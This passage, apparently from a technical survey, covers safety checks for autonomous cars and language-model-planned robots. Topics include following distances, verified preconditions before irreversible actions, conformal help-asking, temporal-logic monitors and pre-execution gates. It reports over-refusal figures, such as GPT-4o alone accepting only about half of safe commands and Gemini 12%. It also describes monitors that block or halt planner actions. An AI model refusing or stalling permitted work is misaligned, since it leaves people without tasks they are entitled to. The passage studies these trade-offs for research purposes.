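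*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) makes the narrower assumption, for a one-tenth-scale racing car, that an opponent keeps its speed and direction for a short time. Any controller, including a neural network, may drive the car until its predicted positions overlap with an obstacle or with an opponent's predicted positions. A safety controller then takes over, but the switch may come too late if the opponent suddenly brakes.

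The safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety depends heavily on B, the hardest braking expected of the car in front. If the rear car keeps the 29 metres calculated above but the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car hits it at about 7 metres per second. To be safe even if the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would have to stay 54 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally at such distances, and they want regulators to set parameters such as B. Choosing B is therefore partly a decision about how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving.

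The car's own fallback depends on friction. If ice or rain halves the available braking, a car at 20 metres per second needs 60 metres to stop instead of 35. If both cars lose half their braking, the safe following distance rises from 29 to 48 metres. A car that doesn't detect the change will keep approving fallbacks it can no longer carry out. REFINE allows for errors in its model of the car, but only up to a fixed bound, and it assumes that the tyres never slide. Liu and colleagues estimated the bound for their small test car from recorded drives, which cannot show how the car would behave on a surface it had never driven on.

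Blocked views are a common problem. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* describes three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which driverless Waymo cars hit a car or cyclist hidden behind a bus, a delivery truck or another large vehicle. The collisions caused only minor injuries. In 2023, Apple reported 11 cases in which a safety driver had to take over a test car because something was blocking its sensors.

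A car can allow for hidden road users by driving slowly enough to stop within the road it can see. With 15 metres of visible road, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 12 metres per second, because the car travels 6 metres during the delay and 144/16 = 9 metres while braking. At that speed it can stop for a stationary obstacle, but a cyclist riding out from behind a truck also reduces the distance available for stopping.

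The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* tracks every place where a hidden road user could be. If the car has watched a side road for several seconds and seen nobody enter, it can rule out some of those places and drive faster while keeping its safety guarantee. The planner also accounts for the safety check when it chooses a speed. Otherwise, it might approach a blind corner too fast and rely on the fallback to brake hard at the last moment.

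A car stopped on a motorway or a level crossing is not safe, although a fallback that ends in a stop assumes that it is. In the REFINE experiment, 17% of drives ended with the car standing on a three-lane road. Each simulation ended at that point, so no vehicle could then hit the car from behind. The 0% crash rate therefore shows that the car hit nothing while moving, but not that its stops were safe.

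Liu and colleagues mention a stricter version of their definition, in which the car must also leave surrounding vehicles enough time to stop. A designer could instead require the fallback to end on the hard shoulder. The stop would then be safer, but fewer manoeuvres would pass the check because the car would always need a free path to the shoulder.

### When a collision can no longer be avoided

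If no manoeuvre avoids a collision, the car can still make it less severe. The car that detected the wall 30 metres ahead hits it at 9 metres per second instead of 20. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so braking has removed 80% of the car's kinetic energy.

Braking is also the best response when the car has wrongly calculated that a collision is certain. Suppose the overtaking car is 7 seconds into its manoeuvre and the oncoming car is 100 metres away. It is too late to finish or to drop back. If the overtaking car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the oncoming car keeps its speed, they collide at a combined speed of 30 metres per second instead of 50. If the oncoming driver also brakes equally hard, starting half a second later, both cars stop with about 9 metres between them.

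The choice becomes controversial when steering could replace one collision with another. Suppose a car can brake and hit a wall at 9 metres per second, or swerve at 20 metres per second with a one-in-ten chance of hitting a cyclist. Using squared speed as a rough measure of harm, braking scores 81 and swerving scores 0.1 × 400 = 40. A planner that minimizes expected harm would swerve, but this would protect the passengers by endangering a cyclist who was not previously at risk. The measure also doesn't account for the passengers' seat belts and airbags, which the cyclist lacks.

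Those who favour minimizing harm argue that any other rule allows injuries the car could have prevented. Their opponents object that a manufacturer has no right to decide who should bear the risk, especially based on characteristics such as age. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government rejected any distinction between potential victims based on personal characteristics. It also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

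Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids most of these comparisons. The model requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but doesn't require it to hit one person to spare another. This rule is easier to verify than a calculation of expected harm, but it can lead to a worse result, for example when lightly scraping a parked car would have prevented a serious crash.

Some engineers consider the dispute unrealistic, because a car can rarely predict with certainty that a collision will happen or who would be hurt. Yan and colleagues can identify when a collision became unavoidable only because they have a record of what every other vehicle did next. But planners also distribute risk in ordinary driving. A car that gives a cyclist an extra half metre of room moves half a metre closer to oncoming traffic, and its designers have to decide how much of that risk its passengers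 should bear.

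## Checking the facts before an irreversible action

A driving planner checks each manoeuvre against the places other road users could reach. A repair robot also depends on facts such as which module is in which slot and whether a shelf is free. Its records may be out of date, and plans written by a language model may rely on assumptions that nobody has checked.

*SafeInferCom* (2026) presents a monitor that checks a language model's plan against a formal description of the task as the model writes it. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the description or failures of perception and execution, so a plan that passes the check can still have the robot put cargo on a shelf that is already full.

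Huang and colleagues, who built the lunar repair simulation described earlier, use a method that checks the facts just before the robot acts. The method, *asymmetric knowledge-level replanning* (AKR), lets the planner propose anything and separately determines which proposals the robot may carry out.

### A different test for each kind of action

AKR divides the robot's physical actions into two classes:

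- A reversible action may run unless the robot knows that one of its preconditions is false.
- An irreversible action may run only if the robot knows that all its preconditions are true.

The two tests give different results only when the robot doesn't know whether a precondition holds. If the inventory lists a spare part in a certain slot, the rover may reach for it without checking first, because finding the slot empty wastes only seconds. But it may not hand over cargo that locks into place just because the inventory lists the stand as free.

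The rover may act on each guess only once. If a reversible action with unverified preconditions doesn't have its expected effect, the rover must check those preconditions before relying on them again.

Older methods apply the same rule to every action. FF-Replan, a replanner from the 2004 planning competition, acts on any assumption not known to be false. The K-replanner, an online planner for robots with incomplete information, verifies the preconditions of every action. Huang and colleagues compared AKR with both rules.

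### What the robot counts as known

The rover keeps a list of facts and marks each one true, false or undecided. At first, it marks as true or false only the facts its designers trust, such as the surveyed positions of the equipment. After that, only measurements can change the list. The planner treats the inventory as guesses, and neither the inventory nor the planner's assertions can turn a guess into a known fact.

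After each action, the rover uses its sensors to classify every expected effect as verified, refuted or unverified. When it puts down an item, for example, it checks that the gripper has opened, that the arm has moved back at least 10 centimetres and that the item is visible where it should be. If the spot is outside the camera's view, the effect is unverified, and the rover marks the fact as undecided even if it had previously recorded it as true or false. If it could only record "yes" or "no", it would have to record a success or failure it had not observed.

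Many judgments are therefore inconclusive. In the full simulation, the rover reached a conclusion in 68% of its judgments about picking up items and 41% of those about removing modules. In return, only 0.26% of its conclusive judgments were wrong.

### The cheapest observations before a deadline

When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the rover looks for the cheapest way to settle them. Let U be the set of undecided preconditions and t the current time. An observation σ takes time c(σ), settles the facts in obs(σ) and must start no later than w(σ). The rover chooses a sequence σ₁, ..., σₖ that minimizes c(σ₁) + ... + c(σₖ), provided that

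- the sets obs(σ₁), ..., obs(σₖ) together contain every fact in U, and
- each observation starts before its deadline, so t + c(σ₁) + ... + c(σᵢ₋₁) ≤ w(σᵢ) for every i.

Few preconditions are undecided at any one time, so the rover can try every combination. These are its main observations:

| Observation | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Read equipment telemetry | 0 s | None |
| Ask a vision model about a camera image | 0.02 s | None |
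| Read a serial plate | 5.7 s | None |
| Identify an item in the gripper | 153.6 s | None |
| Ask Earth for permission | 308.5 s | 308.5 s before Earth sets |

Identifying a held item takes so long because the rover has to put it down, read its plate and pick it up again.

The order of the observations can matter as much as the time they take. In most of the missions, Earth sets 925 seconds after the start, so the rover must ask for permission by 616.5 seconds. Suppose that at 612 seconds it needs both permission and a plate reading, which together take 314.2 seconds in either order. If it reads the plate first, it finishes at 617.7 seconds, too late to ask. If it asks first, the reply arrives at 920.5 seconds, and it can read the plate afterwards.

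### The lunar repair, step by step

The rover has to restore a power unit whose breaker has tripped. With AKR, a successful repair goes as follows:

1. The rover resets the breaker, which trips again after three seconds because a module inside has failed. Resetting is reversible, so the rover could try it without knowing the cause.
2. The rover asks Earth for permission to take a good module from the neighbouring unit, which is under power.
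3. While it waits, it takes the failed module out of the tripped unit. This is reversible because that unit has no power.
4. Permission arrives. The rover removes the good module, which is the only irreversible step.
5. It installs the module and resets the breaker. Telemetry shows that the power is back.

AKR treats permission as a precondition that only a message from Earth can verify, so it needs no special rule for permission. Under the FF-Replan rule, the rover removes the good module without waiting for Earth's reply, because it has no information that Earth will refuse. The median successful repair took 807 seconds with AKR and 694 seconds with the FF-Replan rule.

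### Safety for any planner

Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about AKR. The first states that every irreversible action the robot executes has true preconditions, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. It assumes that

- the trusted information is true at the start;
- the robot's actions change only what the model lists as their effects, and observations change nothing;
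- anything else that can change shows up in the telemetry, which the robot reads immediately before each action;
- all observations and conclusive judgments are correct.

The proof is by induction. The robot's list of facts is correct at the start. Each observation or conclusive judgment adds a true value, and each inconclusive judgment only marks a fact as undecided, so the list stays correct. An irreversible action runs only if all its preconditions are true on the list, so they are also true in the world when it runs.

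The proof does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can test the sensors instead of trying to verify a language model. But the theorem protects only against false preconditions. With permission, the rover could still remove a module that it didn't need. Designers have to include in the preconditions everything that makes an irreversible action acceptable.

### A minimum price for checking

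The second theorem gives a lower bound on the cost of this safety. It applies to any policy that decides using only the clock and this kind of knowledge, and that never executes an irreversible action until it knows all the preconditions are true. Such a policy must settle every undecided precondition before the action. The steps that settle them form a set that covers U, so their total cost is at least that of the minimum-cost covering set.

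Physical actions sometimes establish facts too, and the lower bound on checking time accounts for this. AKR plans only observations, so it can take longer than the bound. In the full simulation, it took exactly the minimum time before 17 of 19 irreversible actions, each time with one 5.7-second plate reading. In the other two cases, it took 154 and 159 seconds to identify a held item, while the bound was 65 seconds.

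The bound covers only the steps that check the facts, and preparing for them can take much longer. In one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read a plate, which requires an empty gripper. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes.

### Ending in the goal or a certified hold

If no sequence of observations can settle the preconditions in time, the second theorem implies that no policy of this kind can execute the action during the rest of the mission. A certified hold rests on this proof, which also requires that the robot can check every fact except permissions and telemetry at any time. The rover also stops with a certificate if Earth refuses permission or if the planner proposes asking after the deadline.

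The third theorem states that execution ends with probability 1, either in a verified goal or in a certified hold. Unlike the other two, it requires a complete planner. It also assumes that

- every action has some minimum chance of working fully and of giving conclusive evidence, whatever happened before;
- until execution ends, a plan of limited length always leads to the goal, and a reversible route always leads to every sensor that the robot can still use.

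The proof counts rounds of planning. Each round settles a fact, uses up a guess, schedules observations, reaches an end or is interrupted by a missed deadline or an outside change. Each of these can happen only a limited number of times. If no action fails, the number of rounds is at most

N = 4P + 2S + X + 2,

where P is the number of facts, S the number of observations available and X the maximum number of outside changes. If actions can fail, every series of N rounds still has some minimum chance of running without a failure. The chance of never finishing therefore shrinks to zero, as it did for a replanning robot in a domain without dead ends.

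For the power repairs, N is 1,523, but actual missions need far fewer rounds. In 1,000 trials with a complete search planner and realistic failure rates, the median was 4 rounds and the maximum was 25.

Nobody can prove that a language model is a complete planner, so the full simulation also limits the number of planner calls and actions. A mission can therefore end at a limit without reaching its goal or producing a certificate, but this doesn't affect the first theorem.

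A certified hold proves that an action is blocked, not that the goal is unreachable. In the lunar repair, there was no other way to restore power, so blocking the action also made the goal unreachable. But if a planner requested permission to remove a module when it didn't need to, a refusal would end the mission even though another repair was possible.

The planner can also cause a hold by being slow. In three runs of the repair, Earth set early. In two, the planner asked for permission in time and the rover finished the repair. In the third, the planner didn't propose asking until 107 seconds after the deadline, and the rover stopped at once.

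### How the three rules performed

Huang and colleagues ran 254,000 simplified trials and 165 runs in a full physical simulation. In the simplified trials, a search planner acted in a randomly generated world. The researchers also corrupted this planner's proposals and the inventory, in some cases making every entry false. In the full simulation, a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, planned for the three rules.

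With correct observations, AKR executed no hazardous action in 21,000 simplified trials. The paper defines a hazardous action as an irreversible action with at least one false precondition. Under the FF-Replan rule, about 7% of the same trials contained a hazardous action, and the corrupted proposals did not cause this. The researchers replayed all 2,033 hazardous trials under this rule, including some with sensor errors. In 1,405 of them, the false precondition had never been checked, and in 616 more, the evidence had been inconclusive. Even without injected faults, only 48 of 1,938 plans that contained an irreversible action included an observation before it.

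In another 28,000 trials of the lunar repair, Earth refused half of the requests. AKR completed the repair in 14,022 trials and ended in a certified hold after Earth refused in 13,965. The FF-Replan rule removed the module before Earth replied in all but one trial, and Earth would have refused in 14,169 of them.

AKR also executed no hazardous action in its 58 runs of the full simulation, though a sample of that size could miss a rare failure. In those runs, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times on its own, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. AKR withheld all 23. The FF-Replan rule executed all 21 that arose in its 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, the rover tried to place cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover could not pick it up. Checking first also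 helped the rover complete this delivery, which it did in five of seven runs with AKR and two of nine with the FF-Replan rule.

The next table compares the rules on nine missions with complications such as wrong records or failed parts, with three runs of each mission under each rule. The *time ratio* is a run's time divided by that of the fastest successful run of the same mission under any rule.

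| | AKR | Check everything (K-replanner) | Check nothing (FF-Replan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median time ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

AKR and the K-replanner rule each spent a total of 39.9 seconds on observations before irreversible actions. The K-replanner rule spent another 69 seconds on observations before reversible actions, but most of its delay came from the extra physical actions around the observations. The simulated clock stopped while the language model ran, which took a median of 744 seconds per run with AKR, so a real mission could take much longer.

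Procedures written in advance were faster on the routine deliveries they covered, taking about 465 seconds compared with 1,201 for AKR. But they completed none of the seven missions with unforeseen faults or an occupied destination, whereas AKR completed 20 of 21 runs of those missions. After engineers revised the procedures for six of the seven missions, one system completed four of them and the other completed all six.

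### When checking blocks the mission

Requiring the rover to verify every precondition can leave it with no permitted action. Suppose the rover is holding an item it hasn't identified. To identify the item, it has to put it down on a support it has confirmed is free. To confirm that a support is free, it has to read the plate there, which requires an empty gripper. But it can't empty the gripper until it has confirmed that a support is free.

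Under the K-replanner rule, 328 of the simplified trials with correct observations ended because the planner ran out of calls. In 319 of them, the rover didn't know what, if anything, it was holding. Huang and colleagues searched 30 of these situations exhaustively and found no permitted plan in 29. No AKR trial ended this way, because AKR lets the rover try putting the item on a support that might not be free.

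The AKR model assumes that if a precondition of a reversible action turns out to be false, the action stops and changes nothing. Real attempts can go wrong in other ways. In the full simulation, the rover dropped an item in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or place one. Five AKR runs failed because an item had landed where the rover could not reach it.

AKR classifies actions by their intended effects, so picking up and placing items count as reversible. These drops were dead ends, but they don't count as hazardous actions, which by definition include only irreversible ones. Under strong reversibility, which considers every possible outcome, picking up an item would not count as reversible for this rover. Reclassifying it as irreversible would require the rover to verify every precondition before each pick, which could bring back the blockage.

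### When the sensors are wrong

The first theorem assumes correct observations, so Huang and colleagues also ran trials in which the sensors returned wrong readings at random. With error rates of up to 2%, AKR executed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials. At 5%, hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials, and at 10% in 4 of 1,000. Hazardous actions stayed rare because a wrong observation leads to a hazard only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action.

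In the full simulation, 0.72% of observations were wrong, well below the level at which hazards appeared, but the error rate varied widely by type of observation. Plate readings were wrong 0.57% of the time, while readings of whether the gripper held anything were wrong in 3 of 64 cases, or nearly 5%. The trials also generated each error independently, whereas on the Moon a low sun could cast shadows that cause errors in several observations at once. The researchers have not yet tested such linked errors.

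### Asking a person when the planner is unsure

Another approach lets the robot act when its planner is confident and ask a person otherwise. *Robots That Ask For Help*, by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, describes one such method, KnowNo. Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The planner, a language model, scores the plastic bowl 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41 and every other option below 0.1. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a threshold, here 0.21. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one had remained, the robot would have carried it out.

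KnowNo sets the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. The designer collects N example tasks and records an error for each, equal to 1 minus the score the model gave the correct option. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, the method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and selects the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, this is the 341st error. The robot then keeps every option for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the selected error.

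The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the 341 smallest is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. When it is, the correct option is in the set, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo uses the largest error in each task, so the guarantee covers whole tasks.

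The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. In a real kitchen, with the target set at 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials.

HERACLEs, a system presented in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023), asks a person for help less often than KnowNo. A conventional planner divides the mission into small tasks, and a language model plans each one. If the model's output is too uncertain, the robot first looks for another useful task and asks for help only if there is none. With Llama 2-13b and a target of 95%, the help rate was 12%, compared with 87% for KnowNo. The guarantee has the same form as KnowNo's, but it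 also requires the conventional planner to be complete, whereas AKR needs a complete planner only to prove that AKR finishes.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model itself for use with conformal prediction. It also calibrates on the worst step of each mission, so its guarantee again holds on average over missions.

### Why an average is weak for one irreversible action

A success rate averaged over tasks can hide a group of tasks that always fail. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

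The same could happen to a robot. Suppose its target is to complete 85% of its tasks correctly, and one task in ten involves an irreversible action. It could get all of those tasks wrong and still meet the target by completing 94.5% of the others. The method does not make the robot more careful when a mistake would be permanent.

Without further assumptions, no method can give the guarantee a designer would prefer, one that holds for each individual case. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any method offering such a guarantee must, in general, give prediction ranges of infinite average length. Similarly, a robot would have to keep every option and always ask. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes more recent attempts at a compromise, such as guarantees that hold for cases similar to the present one.

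A guarantee can cover every sufficiently large group, but it requires many example tasks. Limiting errors over all tasks to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% is enough to limit them to 5% in any group that makes up at least 1% of tasks. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if the guarantee has to hold for every such group. Conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 example tasks to reach 0.05%. With only 400, the robot would keep every option and always ask.

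If the designer knows in advance which decisions matter most, the robot can use a separate threshold for them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures differ in severity. This requires example tasks that involve irreversible actions, and the resulting guarantee still holds only on average. The risks also add up if the robot takes several such actions in one run.

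The examples must also resemble the tasks the robot will face. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee may fail when conditions change and uses a more cautious version that holds for changes up to a fixed size. The designer must choose that size without knowing what the robot will encounter.

AKR's guarantee covers every irreversible action in every run, but only if the sensors are accurate and the preconditions are complete. AKR also gives the robot no way to learn what a person wants, since no sensor can determine which drink someone meant by "a soda". A designer could combine the approaches by making the person's answer a precondition, as AKR does with permission from Earth.

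### Deciding whether to act, look or ask

Recent work treats asking a question as one of several ways a robot can deal with uncertainty. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues that a single confidence score hides what the robot is unsure about. The robot may need to ask a question if an instruction is unclear, or look again if it is unsure whether an action worked. Chen and colleagues add that a robot may reasonably accept more uncertainty before a reversible action than before an irreversible one.

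*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates when a robot should ask a person before acting on its own diagnosis of a failure. Each repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question adds 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking. The robot should therefore ask if p is below about 59%.

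This threshold rises when a mistake is harder to undo. If the wrong repair adds 100 units instead of 10, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is at least 91% reliable. But the threshold never exceeds 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, however bad the mistake, because above that level the robot's own diagnosis is more reliable than the person's definite answers. If neither the diagnosis nor the person's answers are reliable enough for an irreversible action, the robot needs a better observation or permission to stop. The comparison between acting and asking doesn't include those options.

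In Pathak and Krishna's simulated tests, the best source of information was often another sensor. A classifier using force measurements correctly identified why an object had slipped from the gripper in 99% of cases, compared with at most 55% using camera images. Six vision-language models given only the images did no better than always guessing the most common cause, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. For some of these models, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning almost eliminated refusals. Pathak and Krishna conclude that a robot should use measured accuracy and stated costs to decide whether to ask.

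*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds refusal as a third choice. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, CATWAY executes it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction to 100, which a designer might do for irreversible actions, raises this threshold to 98/99, or about 99%.

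Derner tested CATWAY with three language models, each with and without a reasoning step. Neither CATWAY nor a rule based on conformal prediction executed any of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions like those used to calibrate it, CATWAY had a lower average cost than the conformal prediction rule, 0.28 compared with 0.40, though the difference was significant in only two of the six configurations. Their costs did not differ significantly on new kinds of task. CATWAY's caution also led it to execute only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the models chose an action themselves. The tests used written descriptions of scenes, so they don't show how often a robot would misjudge a real one.

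## Enforcing written safety rules, and what this does to task success

A robot can have all its facts right and still do something its owner has forbidden. Owners usually state prohibitions in ordinary sentences, such as "don't light the burner before there is a pan on it", but a program needs a more exact form. Robotics researchers often use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time:

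- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is always true from now on.
- F p: p is eventually true.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true at some point.

The burner rule becomes ¬lit U pan. Even this short formula differs slightly from the sentence, because it also requires the robot to put a pan on the burner eventually.

### From a sentence to a check

In 2023, Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, presented a module that enforces such rules on a robot whose planner is a language model. One of their household rules is "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." It becomes a check in four steps:

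1. A language model finds the phrases that refer to the world and links them to facts the robot can observe. Here the fact is "the fridge is open", or o for short.
2. The model translates the sentence into a formula. A suitable one is G(o → F ¬o), which means that whenever the fridge is open, it is closed at some later step.
3. A person who knows LTL checks the formula.
4. A program converts the formula into an *automaton*, a diagram whose states record what the robot still has to do to keep the rule.

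For the fridge rule, the automaton has two states:

```
                  fridge opens
nothing to do   --------------->   must close the door
(may finish)    <---------------   (may not finish)
                  fridge closes
```

The left-hand state is *accepting*, so a run that ends there satisfies the rule. A monitor updates the automaton's state after each action. While the fridge is open, the robot may chop or stir, but the monitor rejects any proposal from the planner to end the task.

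If the robot's task never ended, this rule would be a liveness property, so the monitor can enforce it only because the task ends. The monitor would still let the door stay open for an hour while the robot chops onions, unless the owner added a deadline.

### Rejecting an action before it is too late

An action can break a rule immediately, or it can make breaking one unavoidable later. Suppose the owner adds a second rule, "after touching raw chicken, never touch the fridge door". The robot opens the fridge and picks up the raw chicken. This breaks neither rule yet, but the robot must then either close the door, which breaks the second rule, or leave it open, which breaks the first.

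A monitor that checks only for immediate violations would let the robot pick up the chicken and then get stuck. A monitor that combines both rules in one automaton finds that no path leads from the next state to an accepting state, so it rejects the pickup. Yang and colleagues' module uses this stricter test.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also checks each move against an automaton, using a formula that includes the task as well as the rules. In one example, a drone must visit a list of rooms, including a blue, a black and an orange one, but may not enter the black or orange room after the blue one. Flying to the blue room first breaks no rule, but the drone could then never complete its list. The automaton has no path to an accepting state after that move, so the planner cannot choose it. Because the formula includes the task, the check also rules out moves after which the rules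 would make the task impossible.

The monitor does not detect dead ends with physical causes, because its automaton represents only the rules. Suppose the owner relaxes the chicken rule so that the robot may touch the door again after washing its gripper. The automaton can now reach an accepting state if the robot washes its gripper and then closes the door. The monitor would therefore allow the robot to pick up the chicken even if the water were cut off and the robot could not wash. To detect this problem, a planner would have to search through combinations of automaton states and kitchen states.

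The two systems also differ in what they do after a rejection. Yang and colleagues' module uses a language model to explain the violation, then prompts the planner for another action. Wu and colleagues' program changes the planner's probabilities directly. In their example, the language model gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. If going to A would make a violation unavoidable, the program sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others, so B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16.

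### Planners that follow rules

Yang and colleagues tested their module on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. In the first set of tests, the rules concerned only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and in the second they also concerned objects. The planner was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Planner | Rooms: success | Rooms: safe | Objects: success | Objects: safe |
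|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Monitor, formulas not checked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With checked formulas, the monitor prevented every violation and barely reduced task success. But success was easy in this test, because every task was possible under its rules and the planner was given an example with the right sequence of actions. With unchecked formulas, the monitor prevented fewer violations and the robot completed fewer tasks. A mistranslated rule can allow what the owner wanted to forbid, or forbid something the task requires.

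The researchers then gave a four-legged Spot robot up to ten rules per task. With the monitor, it succeeded in 98% of runs and was always safe. With the rules only in the prompt, it also succeeded in 98% of runs but was safe in 34%, and it was never safe with more than five rules. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the monitored robot aborted, while the others attempted the task and broke the rules. A current language model would probably follow rules in a prompt better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The monitor's guarantee holds whichever language model is used, provided that the formulas, the observed facts and the predicted effects of actions are correct.

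Wu and colleagues tried to make translation reliable without an expert. Their system paraphrases each command 20 times, translates each paraphrase into 10 formulas, and groups the logically equivalent formulas. It then uses a formula from the largest group. This vote raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands to a robot arm that sorts blocks. Voting removes occasional errors, but the system would still use a wrong formula if most of the translations shared the same misreading.

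The evaluation of the whole system used 500 simulated tasks of each kind. The "safety rate" is the share of plans that complete the task and follow every rule, and the "completion rate" is the share that complete it with or without violations.

| Planner | Drone: completed | Drone: completed within the rules | Blocks: completed | Blocks: completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
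| Safety chip | 91.8% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| SELP without enforcement | 95.4% | 80.8% | 88.4% | 69.6% |
| SELP | 100.0% | 95.2% | 99.4% | 93.6% |

Enforcement raised both measures, probably because the formula includes the task, so a plan that leaves part of it undone also fails the check. It also made the drone's flight time 7.6% longer. The two SELP figures differ by about five percentage points because some plans completed the task but broke a rule. Many of these may be due to mistranslated commands, since the program enforces the formula rather than the original command.

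### Refusing and asking too often

These planners enforce only the rules that someone has given them. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, add a check before planning begins. In their system, SafeGate, a language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. A second stage matches each hazard to a template written by people, which lists the conditions that prevent it. Fixed rules then decide what to do:

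- If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, the gate rejects the command.
- If critical information is missing or a hazard matches no template, the gate defers to a person.
- Otherwise, it authorizes the command.

If someone asks the robot to bring hot coffee to "my daughter", for instance, the gate may need to ask how old she is. For an authorized command, SafeGate compiles the templates into a *task safety contract*. The contract contains invariants that must hold throughout, guards that must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions that stop the robot. A program checks the plan against the contract before execution, and a monitor checks it again at every step.

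Obi and colleagues compared the gate with four other systems on 230 commands that were safe, unsafe or ambiguous. RoboGuard, like SELP, checks plans against rules and cannot defer.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
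| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – | – |

This test ended with the decision to accept or refuse a task, so it does not measure how many tasks were completed. But a robot cannot complete a task it never starts. Without a person to answer its questions, a robot relying on GPT-4o could therefore complete at most 51.8% of the safe tasks, although it would be as safe as SafeGate on the unsafe ones.

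The first two columns overstate SafeGate's advantage. It asked about only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, where asking was the right response, and Obi and colleagues acknowledge that its deferrals need more work. They also wrote both the hazard templates and the test commands, so the templates may fit these commands unusually well. The comparison puts SELP at a disadvantage because SELP enforces restrictions contained in a command, and "Bring the bottle to the person" contains none, even if the bottle holds bleach.

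During execution, a violation of the contract halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every later action. This prevents the planner from overriding a stop. In a kitchen, it would also prevent the robot from turning off a burner it had already lit.

### Correcting movements as they happen

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, many times a second. A filter has to correct the movements themselves, because the model produces no list of named steps for a monitor to check.

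Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter, called AEGIS, for a robot arm. A second model names the object most likely to be in the way. The filter encloses that object and the gripper in two ellipsoids and computes the distance h between them. If the main model proposes a movement u₀, the filter selects the movement u that minimizes

‖u − u₀‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h.

The rule behind this is G(h ≥ 0), which means that h must never fall below zero. The condition on dh/dt enforces it by slowing the gripper as it gets closer. At a distance of 5 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at 1 centimetre, at up to 0.1 metres per second. If the proposed movement already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

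Hu and colleagues placed obstacles in four groups of simulated tasks and ran 1,600 trials. The table compares the original model with the filtered one.

| Tasks | Free of collisions, without → with filter | Success, without → with filter |
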